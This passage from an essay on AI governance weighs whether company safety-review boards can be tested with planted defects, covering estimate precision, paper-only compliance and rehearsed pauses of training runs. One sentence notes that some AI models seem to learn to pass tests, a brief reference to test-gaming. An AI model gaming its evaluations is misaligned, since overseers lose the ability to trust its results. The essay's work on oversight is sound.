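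Ten planted defects are too few for a precise estimate. If the board catches four of them, its true catch rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%, at 95% confidence, and the chance of a defect after approval could be anywhere from about 6% to 19%. With 40 planted defects and 16 caught, the second range would narrow to about 10% to 17%. The 20% chance of a defect before review is also a guess. If only 5% of launches arrived with a defect, approval would lower the chance to 3.2%, again a reduction of about a third.

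### Could the criteria become another checklist?

A company could satisfy all eight criteria on paper. It could set a danger threshold that no model will reach for years, give a veto to someone who would never use it, and plant defects so obvious that any reviewer would catch them. Ontario's hospitals had the checklist and near-perfect reports of its use. If regulators or investors began to grade companies on these criteria, companies would have a reason to meet them only on paper, as Meyer and Rowan's theory predicts.

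Some of the criteria require a result, which is harder to fake than a formal power or procedure. A company can create a veto in an afternoon, but its reviewers can't catch eight of ten defects chosen by someone else unless they know how to find defects. Checking whether a team made a repair also tests a result.

The reply holds only if outsiders choose the defects and keep changing them. Otherwise reviewers will learn to pass the test, as some AI models seem to. A company should also be able to drop a procedure that repeatedly fails such tests, instead of adding another. Rae and Alexander describe skilled people working enthusiastically on activities that hide problems. Those people could be making the system safer instead.

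Emergency measures need a different test, because a procedure for stopping a training run may work even if nobody has ever used it. A company can rehearse the procedure, for example by triggering a false alert at an unexpected hour and timing how long the run takes to pause. Neither rehearsals nor planted defects will reveal a kind of failure that nobody has thought of. To find those, a company needs people with the time and access to look beyond the failures it already tests for, and good results on existing tests don't show that it has such people.
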